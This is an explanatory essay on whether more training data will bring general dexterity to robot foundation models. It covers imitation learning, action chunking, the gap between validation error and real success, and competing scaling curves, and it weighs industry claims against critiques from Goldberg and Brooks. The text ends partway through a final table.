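# Data scaling in robot foundation models and what it implies for dexterity timelines

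## How robots learn manipulation from demonstrations, and how progress is measured

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements for a robot's arms and hands. Engineers train such models mainly on recordings of people or robots doing tasks, such as folding a shirt or loading a washing machine. They took the idea from language models, whose errors shrink in a fairly predictable way as the training text grows. If robot models improve with data in the same way, the rate at which recordings accumulate gives a rough date for machines that can do most manual work. That date could be much later if they don't, or if recordings can't be collected fast enough.

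As the newsletter Construction Physics points out, robots have no data source comparable to what the internet gave language models. People therefore have to make nearly every recording on purpose, so it helps to be exact about what a recording contains and what the numbers on a progress chart measure.

### Learning to fold a shirt

To record a demonstration of shirt folding, a person steers two robot arms through the task while a computer stores the camera images, the angle of every joint and the commanded movement many times a second. Training splits the recording into thousands of examples. For each one, the network predicts the person's next movement from the images and joint angles, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the gap between the prediction and the recorded movement. This method is called behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, and the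 trained network that chooses the robot's movements is called the policy. The training program measures only how closely the predictions match the recorded movements, not whether they would produce a folded shirt.

A policy that accurately predicts a demonstrator's actions often still fails on a robot, because its errors can compound. The recordings contain situations that a competent person produced, but on the robot, each of the policy's own movements changes what the cameras show next. If the gripper closes a centimetre short of a shirt's collar, the fabric hangs in a way that no demonstration contains, so the next prediction is worse, and later ones may be worse still. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound: a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the demonstrator's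 situations can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over a task of $T$ steps. With one error per thousand steps and a task of a hundred steps, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per attempt if errors didn't compound, and as many as 10 in the worst case.

How close a real task comes to the worst case depends on whether the robot can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the trainer runs the policy, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, adds the answers to the training data and trains the policy again. If the expert can recover within a few steps, mistakes then grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions the quadratic growth is unavoidable, even for a learner that can query the expert during training. Mistakes with laundry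 are usually recoverable because a robot can pick up a sleeve it drops, but it can't undo the spill if it drops a full cup.

### What a vision-language-action model adds

Most current robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes one that folds laundry, built at the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes in two or three camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's joint angles. A network of 3 billion parameters, already trained on images and text, processes the pictures and the words. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", produces the movements. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a smooth motion, a technique called flow matching. This design is attractive because the large network brings in what pictures and captions can teach about shirts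 and tables, so the robot recordings only have to supply the rest.

$\pi_0$ outputs movements in action chunks of 50 rather than one at a time. The robot makes up to 50 movements a second, so a chunk covers about a second of motion. It carries out part or all of the chunk before the model receives a new image. Chunks also reduce computation. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which scales the VLA design to 552 billion parameters, runs its large network only once per chunk.

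Executing actions in chunks, with the robot moving for a second without fresh information, helps a great deal. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with and without chunks in simulation. With chunks, average success across 90 tasks rose from 68.9% to 89.2%. On one especially fiddly task, assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, success rose from 28.0% to 75.2%.

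Researchers still disagree about why action chunking helps. Lazzati and colleagues first argue that people pause when they reach a drawer handle, and a policy that looks only at the current image can't reproduce a wait during which the image stays the same. They also argue that a movement planned from a slightly older image is based on a situation in which less error has built up, and that a chunk combines predictions made over different delays, much like averaging several models. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows mathematically that fairly short chunks can prevent errors from building up exponentially, provided the physical system settles down by itself after a disturbance. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested that condition by injecting small errors and tracking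 whether they grew or shrank. Neither playing out the rest of the chunk nor replanning shrank them consistently, so although chunking clearly works, it has not eliminated compounding errors.

Training a VLA usually takes two stages. Pretraining uses a large mixed collection, which for $\pi_0$ was more than 10,000 hours of robot data covering many tasks and several embodiments (robot bodies with their own arms, joints and sensors). Post-training then uses a smaller, cleaner set for a given robot or task. Black and colleagues argue that each stage makes up for a weakness in the other. Polished demonstrations contain few mistakes, and so few examples of how to recover from one. The mixed collection contains many recoveries, but the model also learns slow and sloppy work from it.

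Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) observe in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* that, even with both stages, a policy trained purely by imitation can at best match its demonstrators. Their later Physical Intelligence model also learns from practice. The robot attempts the task, people step in to correct it, a second network estimates which movements brought the task closer to completion, and further training favours those movements. By the company's own measurements, this more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

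### Where the recordings come from

In teleoperation, a person steers the real robot, so every recorded movement is physically possible for it. Each hour of recording occupies both a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel what the gripper touches, and Construction Physics gives this as a reason the method is poorly suited to delicate work.

People make handheld-gripper recordings without a robot, by performing the task with a sensor-equipped gripper that they can carry into any kitchen or workshop. Engineers often call these recordings UMI data, after the Universal Manipulation Interface. A model trained on them still needs post-training before it can control a particular robot.

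Egocentric video is even easier to collect, since the person just wears a camera. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that in May 2026 a startup called Shift offered New Yorkers free apartment cleaning so that it could record the cleaners and sell the data. Such video shows human hands and contains no robot commands, so someone has to translate the hand movements into commands.

In simulation, a virtual robot can get years of practice in hours, and makers of humanoid robots routinely use this to teach walking. Simulation is less useful for manipulation because simulators reproduce friction, cloth and food badly, so a grip that works in simulation may fail in the real world.

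Fleet data come from robots that record while they do paid or useful work. Construction Physics expects this to become the largest source eventually. For now, few robots are good enough to deploy, which Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. The robots already at work also tend to repeat the same motions.

### Action error, progress and success

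The cheapest way to score a policy needs no robot at all. Researchers withhold some demonstrations from training, run the policy on them, and compare its predicted movements with the recorded ones. The result is the validation action error. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, defines it as

$$E = \frac{1}{NHJ}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left|\hat{a}_{n,h,j}-a_{n,h,j}\right|$$

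where $N$ is the number of recorded moments, $H$ the number of steps in the chunk that the robot would carry out, and $J$ the number of joints; $\hat{a}$ is the predicted movement and $a$ the recorded one. Others square the gap instead, which makes large misses count for more. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its own VLA, uses the squared version.

The success rate is the share of real or simulated trials in which the robot completes the whole task. Task progress gives partial credit for milestones on the way, such as opening the washing machine before loading it, so it is nearly always higher. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports 90% progress and 75% success, from ten trials per task, for a model fine-tuned on four new tasks with an average of less than ten hours of data per task. A gap like this is unavoidable on long tasks. If a job has ten stages, the robot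 has a 95% chance of completing each, and the trial ends at the first failure, the robot finishes the job about 60% of the time, but its average progress is about 76%.

The gap between action error and success is harder to reason about. One cause is the compounding described above, which can't appear in recordings where a person has already corrected any mistakes. Another is that there are several good ways to fold a shirt. If the demonstrator took the left sleeve first and the policy reaches for the right, the action error is large, but the shirt may still be folded well. A third is that most of a recording shows arms moving through empty air, where precision hardly matters, while a grasp that decides the outcome may last only a moment.

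Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, tested how well average action error predicts a policy's success. Across 27 versions of simulated policies, the rank correlation between the two was −0.61, where −1 would be ideal. Counting only the decisive moments, and aligning the predictions with how the robot would execute them, brought it to −0.87. But when they varied only the amount of training data, in five steps from 20% to 100% of the set, the correlation for average error was +0.90, meaning it ranked the policies almost exactly backwards. Five policies is thin evidence, but data-scaling curves rely on this same comparison.

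Cowling tested the same link on a real robot, a cheap arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, over 930 trials. Within any one type of model, error fell and success rose with more demonstrations. ACT, for example, succeeded in 1 of 40 trials after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. But among copies of a model trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict which would do better, and across types of model, those with lower error tended to succeed less often. The policy with the lowest error in the study succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

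In 96% of that policy's trials, the arm never moved. The demonstrations began with a short idle period before the operator started, and a policy that stays still scores well on those frames. When Cowling cut the idle openings from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, while the validation error looked slightly worse. These results are limited to one task on one arm, and the trials took place in dimmer light than the recordings. The error figures for different models also cover chunks of different lengths, which explains part of the reversed ranking.

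Before VLAs, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) noted in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that the training objective is only a stand-in for task success, so the lowest validation loss is a poor criterion for choosing a policy. A falling error is decent evidence that a model is learning from its data, but measuring how often it succeeds at a task, such as folding a shirt, requires running it on a robot.

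### Two curves for the value of more data

Claims about scaling usually take one of two mathematical forms. The first is the power law,

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the error, $D$ the amount of data, $D_c$ a constant (the amount of data at which the error equals 1) and $\alpha$ the exponent. Every doubling of data cuts the error by the same percentage. Take $D_c$ = 100 hours and $\alpha$ = 0.3, numbers chosen purely for illustration. A doubling then removes 19% of the error, and halving the error takes about ten times the data. The exponent matters enormously: at $\alpha$ = 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times the data.

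The second form is log-linear,

$$L = a - b\ln D$$

and here every doubling subtracts the same absolute amount, $b \ln 2$. With $a$ = 1.25 and $b$ = 0.109, each doubling takes off about 0.075. These values make the line meet the power law at 1,000 and at 10,000 hours.

| Hours of data | Error, power law | Error, log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
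| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | −0.25 |

An average of absolute or squared gaps can't be negative, so the log-linear form must eventually break down. It becomes implausible well before then, because each doubling removes a larger share of the remaining error. In the example, a doubling from 1,000 hours removes 15%, a doubling from 10,000 hours removes 30%, and the doubling from 50,000 to 100,000 hours removes all of it. A success rate that gains a fixed number of points per doubling has the same problem, since it would eventually pass 100%.

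The log-linear form can still be useful for summarizing data in hand. At 3,000 hours the two curves give 0.36 and 0.38, a difference that a noisy experiment could easily miss. Extrapolating from such a short range is unreliable because both curves fit the data there but disagree completely at ten times as much data. The power law is safer, but it is also too optimistic in the long run because its error approaches zero. A more realistic curve flattens out above zero, since demonstrators differ from one another and no amount of data lets a policy predict which sleeve a particular person will take first.

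Neither curve directly measures success. Suppose the failure rate per stage fell in proportion to the error, which is a generous assumption. In the ten-stage job above, halving the failure rate per stage from 5% to 2.5% would raise success from 60% to 78%, and halving it again would raise success to 88%. Each further halving adds fewer percentage points, and the last few points are the ones an employer would care about.

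### What counts as general dexterity

General dexterity here means the ability to do most manual tasks an adult can do, in unfamiliar places, at near-human speed and reliability, with little or no task-specific data. Impressive results can fall well short of this standard.

One kind of result is high reliability on a task the model was tuned for. Amin and colleagues had their robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, after demonstrations and practice on that job. That is reliable enough to be useful in practice, but it doesn't show how well the robot would do on a task nobody had prepared it for.

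In one experiment in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a robot succeeded 75% of the time across four household jobs, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in environments and with objects that it had not seen in training. The training data did include the jobs themselves, though, and an adult would fail at them far less often.

Unfamiliar tasks are harder still. On a benchmark of simulated kitchens, Xiaomi's model succeeded at 80.2% of the short tasks and 57.1% of the multi-step tasks that were in its training data, but at 32.1% of the multi-step tasks that were not. Success rates also leave out speed. A robot that takes ten minutes to fold each shirt can still score 100%, so a success rate is weak evidence of general dexterity unless throughput is reported too.

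## The case that more data will bring general dexterity within years

Robots are still well short of general dexterity, but several groups that train them expect more data to keep closing the gap. Two American startups, Generalist AI and Dyna Robotics, hold the boldest versions of this view, while Xiaomi's robotics team and GEAR, a research group at the chipmaker NVIDIA, are more cautious. All four borrow from the history of language models. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) quotes an influential statement of the scaling idea, the writer Gwern's 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis", which attributed recent advances in AI to bigger models, bigger datasets and more computing power.

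None of the four groups sets out the full argument in its announcements of these models, and none of those announcements puts a date on general dexterity. Pieced together from what they have written, the argument goes like this:

1. A policy's prediction error falls predictably as its training data grows.
2. Lower error makes robots succeed more often.
3. Cheap recordings of people can replace teleoperation.
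4. The supply of those recordings can grow by orders of magnitude.
5. So robots will master harder and harder tasks on a roughly foreseeable schedule, and most manual work is only years away.

The argument also helps companies raise money. Generalist AI raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). By August it was negotiating at a valuation close to $3 billion, according to CzechCrunch's *Vědci opustili skvělé kariéry a plní si miliardový sen*. This financial interest is a good reason to check each step of the argument, though it doesn't make any step false.

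### From more data to better robots

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, makes the most explicit claim that error falls predictably as training data grows. The company pretrained copies of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of data, post-trained them on the same tasks, and found that the remaining error followed a power law. It uses the law to estimate how much pretraining data would bring a customer's task down to a given error, and how much task-specific data that would save. For clothes handling, which includes buttoning and hanging garments, it projects the error of a model pretrained on a billion recorded movements.

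Generalist AI adds the condition that the network must be large enough. Its models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving with new data, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. This helps the scaling case, because a plateau in a small model needn't mean that more data has stopped being useful.

The other groups also find that performance improves with more data. Dyna Robotics (2026) reports that robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour of human video, and calls this the first human-to-robot scaling law. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from the GEAR group, had reported one six months earlier, though its law is log-linear. Xiaomi's team reports a steady fall in error without fitting a formula. The groups therefore don't agree on the shape of the curve, which determines how much ten times the data would improve performance.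 It's also unclear whether the gains come from more demonstrations or from a wider range of objects and places, since a random sample with twice the hours contains more of all three. Experiments that vary demonstrations, objects and places separately are the best test of the premise that more data improves performance.

The groups cite trials on real robots as evidence that lower error leads to better performance. In Generalist AI's blind comparisons, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. Zheng and colleagues found that validation error closely tracked how much of each task the robot completed, and Xiaomi's robots did better in unfamiliar homes as pretraining data grew. Cowling found that error can rank policies badly, as did Huang and colleagues, but the companies compare only copies of one model trained on different amounts of data. In that narrower comparison, error did track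 success for Cowling, though not for Huang and colleagues.

A defender of scaling could set aside prediction error and argue directly that more data leads to success. That argument would be more robust but would lose most of the predictability, because the laws that Generalist AI and the GEAR group fitted are for error. The main evidence on whether success follows comes from robot trials after pretraining on handheld-gripper recordings.

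The claim that human recordings can replace teleoperation rests on models pretrained without any robot. Generalist AI says that GEN-1, its model of April 2026, was first trained on data from low-cost devices worn by people, then needed only about an hour of robot data for each task it was tested on. The company adds that these recordings include fast movements, because people wearing the devices move at a natural pace, while teleoperators are slowed by delays, poor visibility and the lack of touch. Dyna Robotics, whose co-founder Jason Ma says that "action data is scarce, but video is everywhere", goes further and does without the special gripper too.

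Zheng and colleagues in the GEAR group make a weaker claim, that human demonstrations amplify the value of robot data "rather than replacing" it. Xiaomi's practice is closer to GEAR's than to Dyna's, since *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a post-training set with over 7,200 hours of the company's own robot recordings. "Replace" can mean no teleoperation during pretraining or no teleoperation at all, and all four groups still used robot recordings to get their models working on robots. Experiments with egocentric video test how little robot data a model needs.

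An hour of robot data per task is not much, but a robot with general dexterity should mostly not need task-specific data. Generalist AI addresses this with GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, which takes a video clip of three to twelve seconds as its instruction. CzechCrunch reports a success rate of nearly 60% at the first attempt across about ten tasks, and over 80% after five minutes of tuning. If those figures hold up on a wider range of tasks, the hour of robot data will be a much weaker objection to the claim that general dexterity is only years away.

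The GEN-0 announcement includes a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Generalist AI had 270,000 hours at that point and was adding over 10,000 a week. Dyna, which has pretrained on a million hours of video, speaks of a "clear path" to 10 million. These totals are enormous for robotics, but on either kind of curve, progress depends on the number of doublings. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, going from 270,000 to 540,000 takes 27 weeks, and the next doubling takes 54. Generalist AI said that collection was accelerating, but its next published total, five months later, was just over half a million hours, which implies an average of not much more than 10,000 a week. For dexterity to arrive on schedule, the rate of collection has to keep multiplying, so the premise depends on how much an hour of data costs and how many people will record it.

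Generalist AI expects each generation of model to master a new set of more complex tasks. The best support for this may be a result from Dyna. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* highlights that robots never managed to turn a key in a lockbox after pretraining on up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time after a million. If skills can appear that abruptly, a robot's failure at a task today is weak evidence that more data won't fix it. But the earlier results, all zero, gave no basis for predicting when the robots would succeed. Average error may fall smoothly while individual tasks become possible at times that are hard to predict. Even then, a robot that usually turns the key may be far from reliable enough to employ, so the case for general dexterity within years also depends directly on how hard it is to gain the last few percentage points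 of success.

### The comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Generalist AI explains its progress by comparing GEN-0 to OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and GEN-1 to GPT-3. In Generalist AI's account, GPT-2 showed that one model could learn many tasks by scaling up, but it was hard to turn into a useful product. GPT-3 showed that the scaling laws held, and it was good enough for some paid work, such as writing advertisements. The comparison is loose, though, since Li (2026), in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, describes the later GEN-1.5 as only "approaching" the GPT-3 moment.

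GEN-1.5 resembles GPT-3 in one technical respect. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and GEN-1.5 can learn one from a short clip. Li describes a robot that had learned to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers swapped the brush for a banana, the robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with it.

The analogy to GPT-2 and GPT-3 is weaker as evidence about data. Vedder recounts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that researchers kept the same training objective between those models, scaled up the architecture and added text, so they could credit the improvement to scale. Generalist AI changed many things at once. On the tasks it compared, average success rose from 64% with GEN-0 to 99% with GEN-1, which means failures fell by a factor of 36 while the dataset roughly doubled. If doubling the data had halved the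 failure rate, which would be an excellent return, 18% of attempts would still have failed. Something other than the extra hours of data must account for much of the improvement. Generalist AI also credits better algorithms, learning from practice, human guidance and new ways of running the model, and says it is more accurate to call GEN-1 a "system" than a model. These other improvements are good news for robots, but a data-scaling curve can't predict them.

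Language models could also draw on text that already existed. Vedder calls web crawling a "novelty pump" because, once researchers removed duplicates, almost every new page contained something the model hadn't seen, so adding pages kept helping. Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that language training sets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Robot companies have to pay for every hour of data, and also for novelty, since the thousandth recording of someone folding the same box teaches a model very little. Generalist AI found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume, so raw hours are a poor measure of progress, including the company's own.

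Language models were also easier to evaluate. A computer can score one on thousands of questions overnight, while someone has to reset the table after every robot trial. Zheng and colleagues gave most tasks 20 trials, ten for each of two training runs, and used an image overlay to help the operator put the objects back in the same place. Even so, a robot with a true success rate of 70% could easily score from 50% to 90% over 20 trials. Outsiders can also rerun a public language benchmark, whereas Dyna designed, ran and scored its own tests and has released neither weights nor code. topicqueue points out that 27 of Dyna's 39 tests of action prediction use a public dataset, so a partial check is possible. Xiaomi has released its weights and evaluation scripts.

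The most important difference may be that GPT-3's early customers could tolerate mistakes more easily than a robot's customers can. A copywriter could ask GPT-3 for ten slogans and discard nine, but a robot can't undo dropping a plate. A robot that packs 100 boxes an hour at 99% reliability needs help about once an hour, which is fine in a staffed warehouse but much less attractive in an unstaffed one. So a robot model may have to be considerably better than GPT-3 was before it finds a comparable market, and developers would collect less data from deployed robots until then.

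Robotics has some advantages that OpenAI lacked in 2020, the most important being the pretrained vision-language model inside a VLA. The newer world-action models, such as Dyna's, start instead from a model that has learned from video how scenes change, as NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains. Either starting point can reduce the number of robot recordings needed, though nobody has shown by how much overall. The vision-language model was not enough in Xiaomi's tests, where a policy that skipped pretraining on gripper recordings and went straight to post-training succeeded only 26% of the time. Generalist AI makes less use of pretrained models, since it says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own data.

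Computing power and software are also already available. The GEAR group could use 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips for pretraining. Xiaomi had an existing vision-language model write captions for more than 100,000 hours of recordings. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that this took roughly two weeks, whereas human annotators would have been prohibitively slow. Computing still costs money, and Xiaomi's budget limited its data-scaling tests to about 20,000 of those hours. But companies can rent computing power, and in the same tests, adding data helped more than enlarging the model. Robotics' advantages mostly help developers get more out of each recording. Developers still have to produce the recordings, while obtaining data was the easiest part for language models.

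### What the scaling camp declines to claim

The groups qualify their results more than their headlines suggest. Generalist AI claims mastery only of "simple physical tasks". It says that some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99% reliability, and that others would need even higher reliability or speed to be useful. It also sees both benefits and risks in improvisation. A robot that invents a way to recover a slipping part is impressive, but a customer may not want it to improvise around fragile goods, and the company says it needs better ways to steer such behaviour.

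Xiaomi's team reports gains that shrink as the data grows but show "no sign of saturation" within the range it tested. The team also writes that scaling robot learning "differs fundamentally" from scaling on web data, because robot recordings are expensive and cover few places and tasks. Its paper still follows the language-model recipe closely, which the team says cheaper gripper recordings make possible.

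Dyna Robotics hedges its claims the least. It originally announced that DYNA-2 had completed tasks 1.55 times as often as its predecessor. It now says that both models succeeded 99.9% of the time and that the 1.55 refers to how often the result met a customer's quality standard. The company called this correction "a minor text change". Better-folded napkins are worth paying for, but the corrected figure doesn't show that the robot fails less often.

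The most useful caveat is in *EgoScale*. Its introduction says the scaling law "enables us to extrapolate", but in the results Zheng and colleagues write that they "do not extrapolate beyond the measured range", which ends at about 20,000 hours. Their formula shows why the second statement is the wiser one:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\ln D$$

The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the fitted error would then turn negative at about 3,000 hours, well inside the measured range, so $D$ is presumably in thousands of hours. If so, the fitted error reaches zero at around 3 million hours, or anywhere from about 1 to 18 million given the rounding of the coefficients. As with any log-linear fit, the trend has to flatten before then, and Dyna's target of 10 million hours may well lie beyond the point where it does.

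## The case that data is too scarce or is the wrong bottleneck

Even Dyna's target of 10 million hours is little more than 1% of the experience that one well-known estimate attributes to a vision-language model. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, used that estimate in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), to argue that general-purpose robots could be a very long way off. He worries that nobody can collect enough recordings soon. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks objects that most of the recordings leave out touch, so collecting more of them won't produce dexterity.

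### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models, a figure he credits to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, the first author of the $\pi_0$ paper. The largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of robot experience and had taken less than a year to collect. At that rate, he writes, a robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset is 100,000 years away.

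He doesn't show the conversion from text to years, but it's easy to reproduce. Construction Physics puts the training sets of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. For 20 trillion tokens, that gives

$$\frac{20\times 10^{12}}{1.3\times 300\times 60}\approx 855\text{ million hours},$$

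or about 97,500 years of reading around the clock. Goldberg's round 100,000 years comes to 877 million hours. His one year of robot data is 8,766 hours, close to the 10,000 or so behind $\pi_0$.

The gap is smaller now. Generalist AI has half a million hours of recordings, or 57 years, and Dyna has a million hours of video, or 114 years. Goldberg probably wouldn't count the video, since he wants images paired with robot motion commands. Even if he did, the combined total would still be nearly 600 times smaller than the text and images. The time needed to collect the rest depends on how fast collection grows, and his 100,000-year estimate assumes a constant rate.

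### Whether robots need that much

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a robot needs as many hours of practice as a person would need to read a language model's training data. Reading time depends on how fast people read, not on how much a model can learn from an hour of data. Counting tokens instead gives very different answers depending on how many tokens a camera image counts as.

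*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post in the newsletter It Can Think, estimates how long it would take to collect as much robot data as the 2 trillion tokens used to train the language model Llama 2. At ten useful tokens per second, one for each camera frame, it would take roughly 6,300 years of continuous recording. The post multiplies this by about ten to allow for downtime and useless footage, then rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. But it also notes that an image really takes up hundreds of tokens, nearly all of which it assumes to be worthless. If 100 tokens per frame were useful, the estimate would fall to 700 robot-years.

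The amount of data robots need is also debatable. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to Construction Physics, which would take a person about 13 million hours to read. That is 1.5% of Goldberg's total and not far above what Dyna hopes to collect.

A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 120,000 hours, and most twenty-year-olds can do most manual work after a little instruction. So manual work doesn't inherently require 877 million hours of experience. Robots may still need far more experience than people do, because people start with an evolved brain, choose what to practise, and can feel what they're holding.

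Robots may also need more data than Goldberg's total. *It Can Think* concedes that the hard part may be the physical interaction between gripper and object, in which case simulation and human video would be poor substitutes for robot data. In a debate at a robotics conference in May 2025, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL argued that real-world data is scarce while tasks vary without limit, so scaling data blindly could produce brittle robots (MIT CSAIL, *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*).

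The 100,000-year figure is therefore a good measure of how small robot datasets are, but a poor estimate of how much data robots need. Only scaling curves for robots can provide that estimate. If Goldberg is right, error should keep falling as data grows, but robots trained on 10 million hours of data should still struggle with unfamiliar tasks, because either the scaling exponent is small or general dexterity requires a very low error. A robot that could do most unfamiliar manual jobs after 10 million hours would refute him. A curve that flattened by then would also count against his view, since he believes that enough data will eventually work.

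### Putting robots to work first

Goldberg accepts computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general learning methods have repeatedly overtaken hand-designed ones, but doubts that the public and investors will wait long enough. He also thinks simulation and online video are unreliable shortcuts. In simulation, an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doesn't expect researchers to recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future.

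Goldberg proposes building robots that are useful now by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as software that plans an arm's path from geometry. Engineers can test and replace each part separately, which makes it easier to reach the reliability that customers need. The robots then record data as they work, which helps them improve and take on similar jobs. His main example in manipulation is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Its machines have sorted over 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years' worth of data in four years, though they still drop a parcel a few times an hour and need a person's help.

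Those 22 years are about 193,000 hours, many times the one-year dataset in Goldberg's calculation. Yet Ambi's robots sort and stack parcels and are not general-purpose machines. Goldberg's plan therefore depends on how well data from one job carries over to the next. Construction Physics reports that Physical Intelligence is trying something similar at a chocolate factory near its offices.

It Can Think replies on behalf of scaling that a company needn't rely on one robot or one kind of data. It imagines 1,000 robots, with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every robot-year. Dividing 70,000 years by 1,000, by ten and by ten again gives 0.7 years, for perhaps a billion dollars. This is too optimistic even on the post's own figures. One year of robot data plus ten each of simulation and video makes 21 years, not 100, so simple addition gives a little over three years.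 The post acknowledges that dividing by both tens assumes simulation and video multiply each other's value. Both calculations also treat an hour of simulation as equal to an hour on a real robot.

It is doubtful that simulation can supply the data needed for contact-heavy work. Understanding AI describes an Allen Institute for AI project that generated 5,704 hours of simulated practice across 94,200 environments and produced a model that could make a real robot put an apple on a plate. The researchers didn't attempt cloth, food or tight insertions, which they consider an open problem for simulation. Human video has done better than Goldberg expected, for instance in EgoScale's tests with a 22-joint hand.

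In the 2025 debate, Russ Tedrake of MIT defended the value of data by describing a two-armed robot with simple grippers that his team trained to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the team collected demonstrations across more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. But Tedrake also said that robots need force and touch sensors, so he and Brooks disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

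### What cameras leave out

Brooks has worked on robots since the 1970s, and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why anyone would bother with them when humanoids are coming. So he has a commercial interest in this argument, as the scaling companies do in theirs.

He begins with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, the successes that inspired the scaling camp. All three learned from huge datasets, but engineers had already found good ways to present the data. Speech systems, for example, usually receive sound that software has cut into short slices and separated into frequency bands. Those methods came from telephone engineering, where engineers had shown that listeners could still understand the compressed signal. Touch has no such history, and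 nobody has a standard way to record a touch, send it somewhere and play it back.

Human hands rely heavily on touch. Brooks cites an estimate of 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

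Figure and Tesla have said they train their humanoids on video of people at work. Brooks thinks visual data alone "can't possibly be enough". He also suspects that the policies learn the wrong thing. They map current sensor readings straight to a movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

The match videos support a weaker conclusion than his. The woman did light the match. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, and she had a lifetime of practice with touch, so the videos didn't test vision alone. Still, her success suggests that losing the sense of touch mostly reduces speed and reliability. Both matter a lot here because general dexterity includes working at near-human speed.

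A little statistics shows what Brooks's objection implies for a scaling curve. Let $a$ be the demonstrator's next movement, $v$ everything the cameras and joint sensors have recorded, and $t$ what the demonstrator felt. If error is the average squared gap, the best possible policy without touch still has an error of

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid v)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid v,t)] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[a\mid v,t]\mid v)\big],$$

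where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average and $\mathrm{Var}$ the remaining spread. The first term on the right is the error that would remain even with touch. The other is the part of the movement that depends on touch and that the cameras can't reveal. More data doesn't shrink it, so a vision-only curve would flatten out at a higher floor.

Touch might instead only speed up learning. A pressure reading directly shows that a grasp has begun, but with enough examples a policy might learn to detect this from images. The table compares the two possibilities, using the earlier illustrative power law ($D_c$ = 100 hours, $\alpha$ = 0.3) plus a floor of 0.10 for vision. In one case touch halves the data needed, and in the other it lowers the floor to 0.02.

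| Hours of data | Vision only | Touch halves the data needed | Touch lowers the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
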